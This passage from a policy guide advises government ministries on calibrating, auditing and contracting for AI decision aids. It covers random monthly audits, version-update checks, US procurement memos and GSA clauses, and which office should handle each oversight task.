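It is also best to monitor an outcome the food programme can't change, like the harvest. If staff recorded hunger instead, they might find almost none in the 40 districts, because the food arrived. An analyst who recalibrated the decision aid on those reports would cut its 60% to nearly zero, and the next year the ministry would send nothing. When no such outcome exists and the budget can't cover every district with the same stated risk, the ministry can choose among those districts by lottery. This is fair to them, and comparing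 the winners with the rest shows both the risk without help and the effect of helping.

### Updates and monthly checks

A calibration result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Suppose a ministry has found that answers its aid rates at 80% are correct 65% of the time, and has programmed the screen to show 65% instead. If the vendor then installs a version whose 80% answers are correct 80% of the time, officials will still see 65% and will spend time checking answers they could have used. If the new version's 80% answers were correct less than 65% of the time, officials would trust them too much. Changing the aid's instructions or its document collection can also alter its calibration.

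The contract should therefore require that the old version stay in use until the new one has passed a test on the questions held in reserve. This takes little work for a wealth map, because the ministry already has measured scores for its 50 calibration villages. The analyst only has to run the new model on those villages and find the new 46th error. The check works as long as the measurements are recent and the vendor has not used them in training.

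Between updates, an official can draw 20 of the aid's answers at random each month, including the most confident ones, and trace each to its source. At ten minutes per answer, this takes 40 hours a year. If three in ten answers are marked "90%", the year's 240 checks will include about 72 of them, which is enough to repeat the acceptance test. One month's checks are weak evidence because they include only about six such answers, and two or more of the six will be wrong 11% of the time even if the "90%" label is accurate. A complaints inbox is also useful, but it collects only the errors that somebody noticed.

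### What procurement rules require

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo of 11 December 2025, Vought (2025) told US federal agencies to include two principles in new contracts for language models. The memo carries out an executive order aimed mainly at political bias, but the first principle also requires models to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

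The memo binds US agencies, except for national security systems. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued guidance for putting the requirements into its own contracts. Each agency decides whether the rules apply to predictive models such as poverty maps.

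Under the memo, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask how the model is instructed to respond when information is incomplete, and how its accuracy differs between ambiguous and straightforward questions, in several languages if necessary. But the memo sets no pass mark and doesn't require a calibration test, so a vendor could comply even if its model is right only 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence.

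Vought also notes that a buyer who goes through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to share information. Many ministries will buy this way, and they should get the developer's written agreement to cooperate before they sign.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages contracts used across the US government, has written a standard clause on the subject. Its June 2026 draft repeated the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, describe other terms of that draft which would suit a ministry well:

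- The government could run unannounced tests with questions it had not disclosed.
- Contractors would have to give 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model.
- They would have seven days to report a change that might make it less truthful, once they had identified it.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency issued the clause on about 1 October as a deviation from its acquisition regulation, ahead of formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the language took effect on 19 October and includes changes that industry groups had requested. A ministry can therefore use the June terms as a drafting model but shouldn't cite them as current US law.

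None of this binds a government elsewhere. IGC advises low- and middle-income countries to test models on their own data and tasks and to make vendors demonstrate performance in local languages, but this advice has no legal force. A ministry can make it enforceable by writing a measurable term into the contract. For example, the term could require that, of 70 independent local answers the aid marks 90%, no more than 11 are wrong. Anyone with the answer key could check that in an afternoon, whereas a requirement that the aid "acknowledge uncertainty" would invite argument over every answer.

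### Who does the work

South Africa's invented references went unnoticed because nobody had the job of checking them. A contract for a decision aid should name the office responsible for each task below.

| Office | Before purchase | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Discloses the origin of the training data and supplies a fixed version for testing | Announces changes and keeps the old version available until the new one passes |
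| Ministry | Defines the decision, the costs of error and the pass marks | Keeps the log and names an official who can suspend the aid |
| Statistical office | Writes the test cases and holds the answers | Draws the random audits and measures outcomes |
| Donor | Pays for the test | Pays for audits for as long as the aid is in use, and publishes the results |
| Outside auditor | Confirms that the pass marks came before the results | Regrades a sample and reports to parliament |

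The division matters because most of these offices have a reason to want the aid to succeed. The vendor wants the sale, the minister may already have announced the project, and the donor may have paid to develop it. The statistical office has less at stake in the purchase, but it may depend on the same government for its budget, so the auditor should have direct access to the answer key and the log.

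In a small country, the same few people may fill several of these roles. The statistical offices of two neighbouring countries could then write and grade each other's tests, provided each verifies the facts about its own country. If the budget covers only one continuing task, it should be the random audit, because a log or a complaints inbox can't reveal errors that nobody looked for.

The official who can suspend the aid needs a written rule for using that power. For example, the aid could lose its authority to exclude districts after one failed audit and regain it only after passing a new test. Until then, officials would use the fallback rule they wrote for cases in which the aid abstains.
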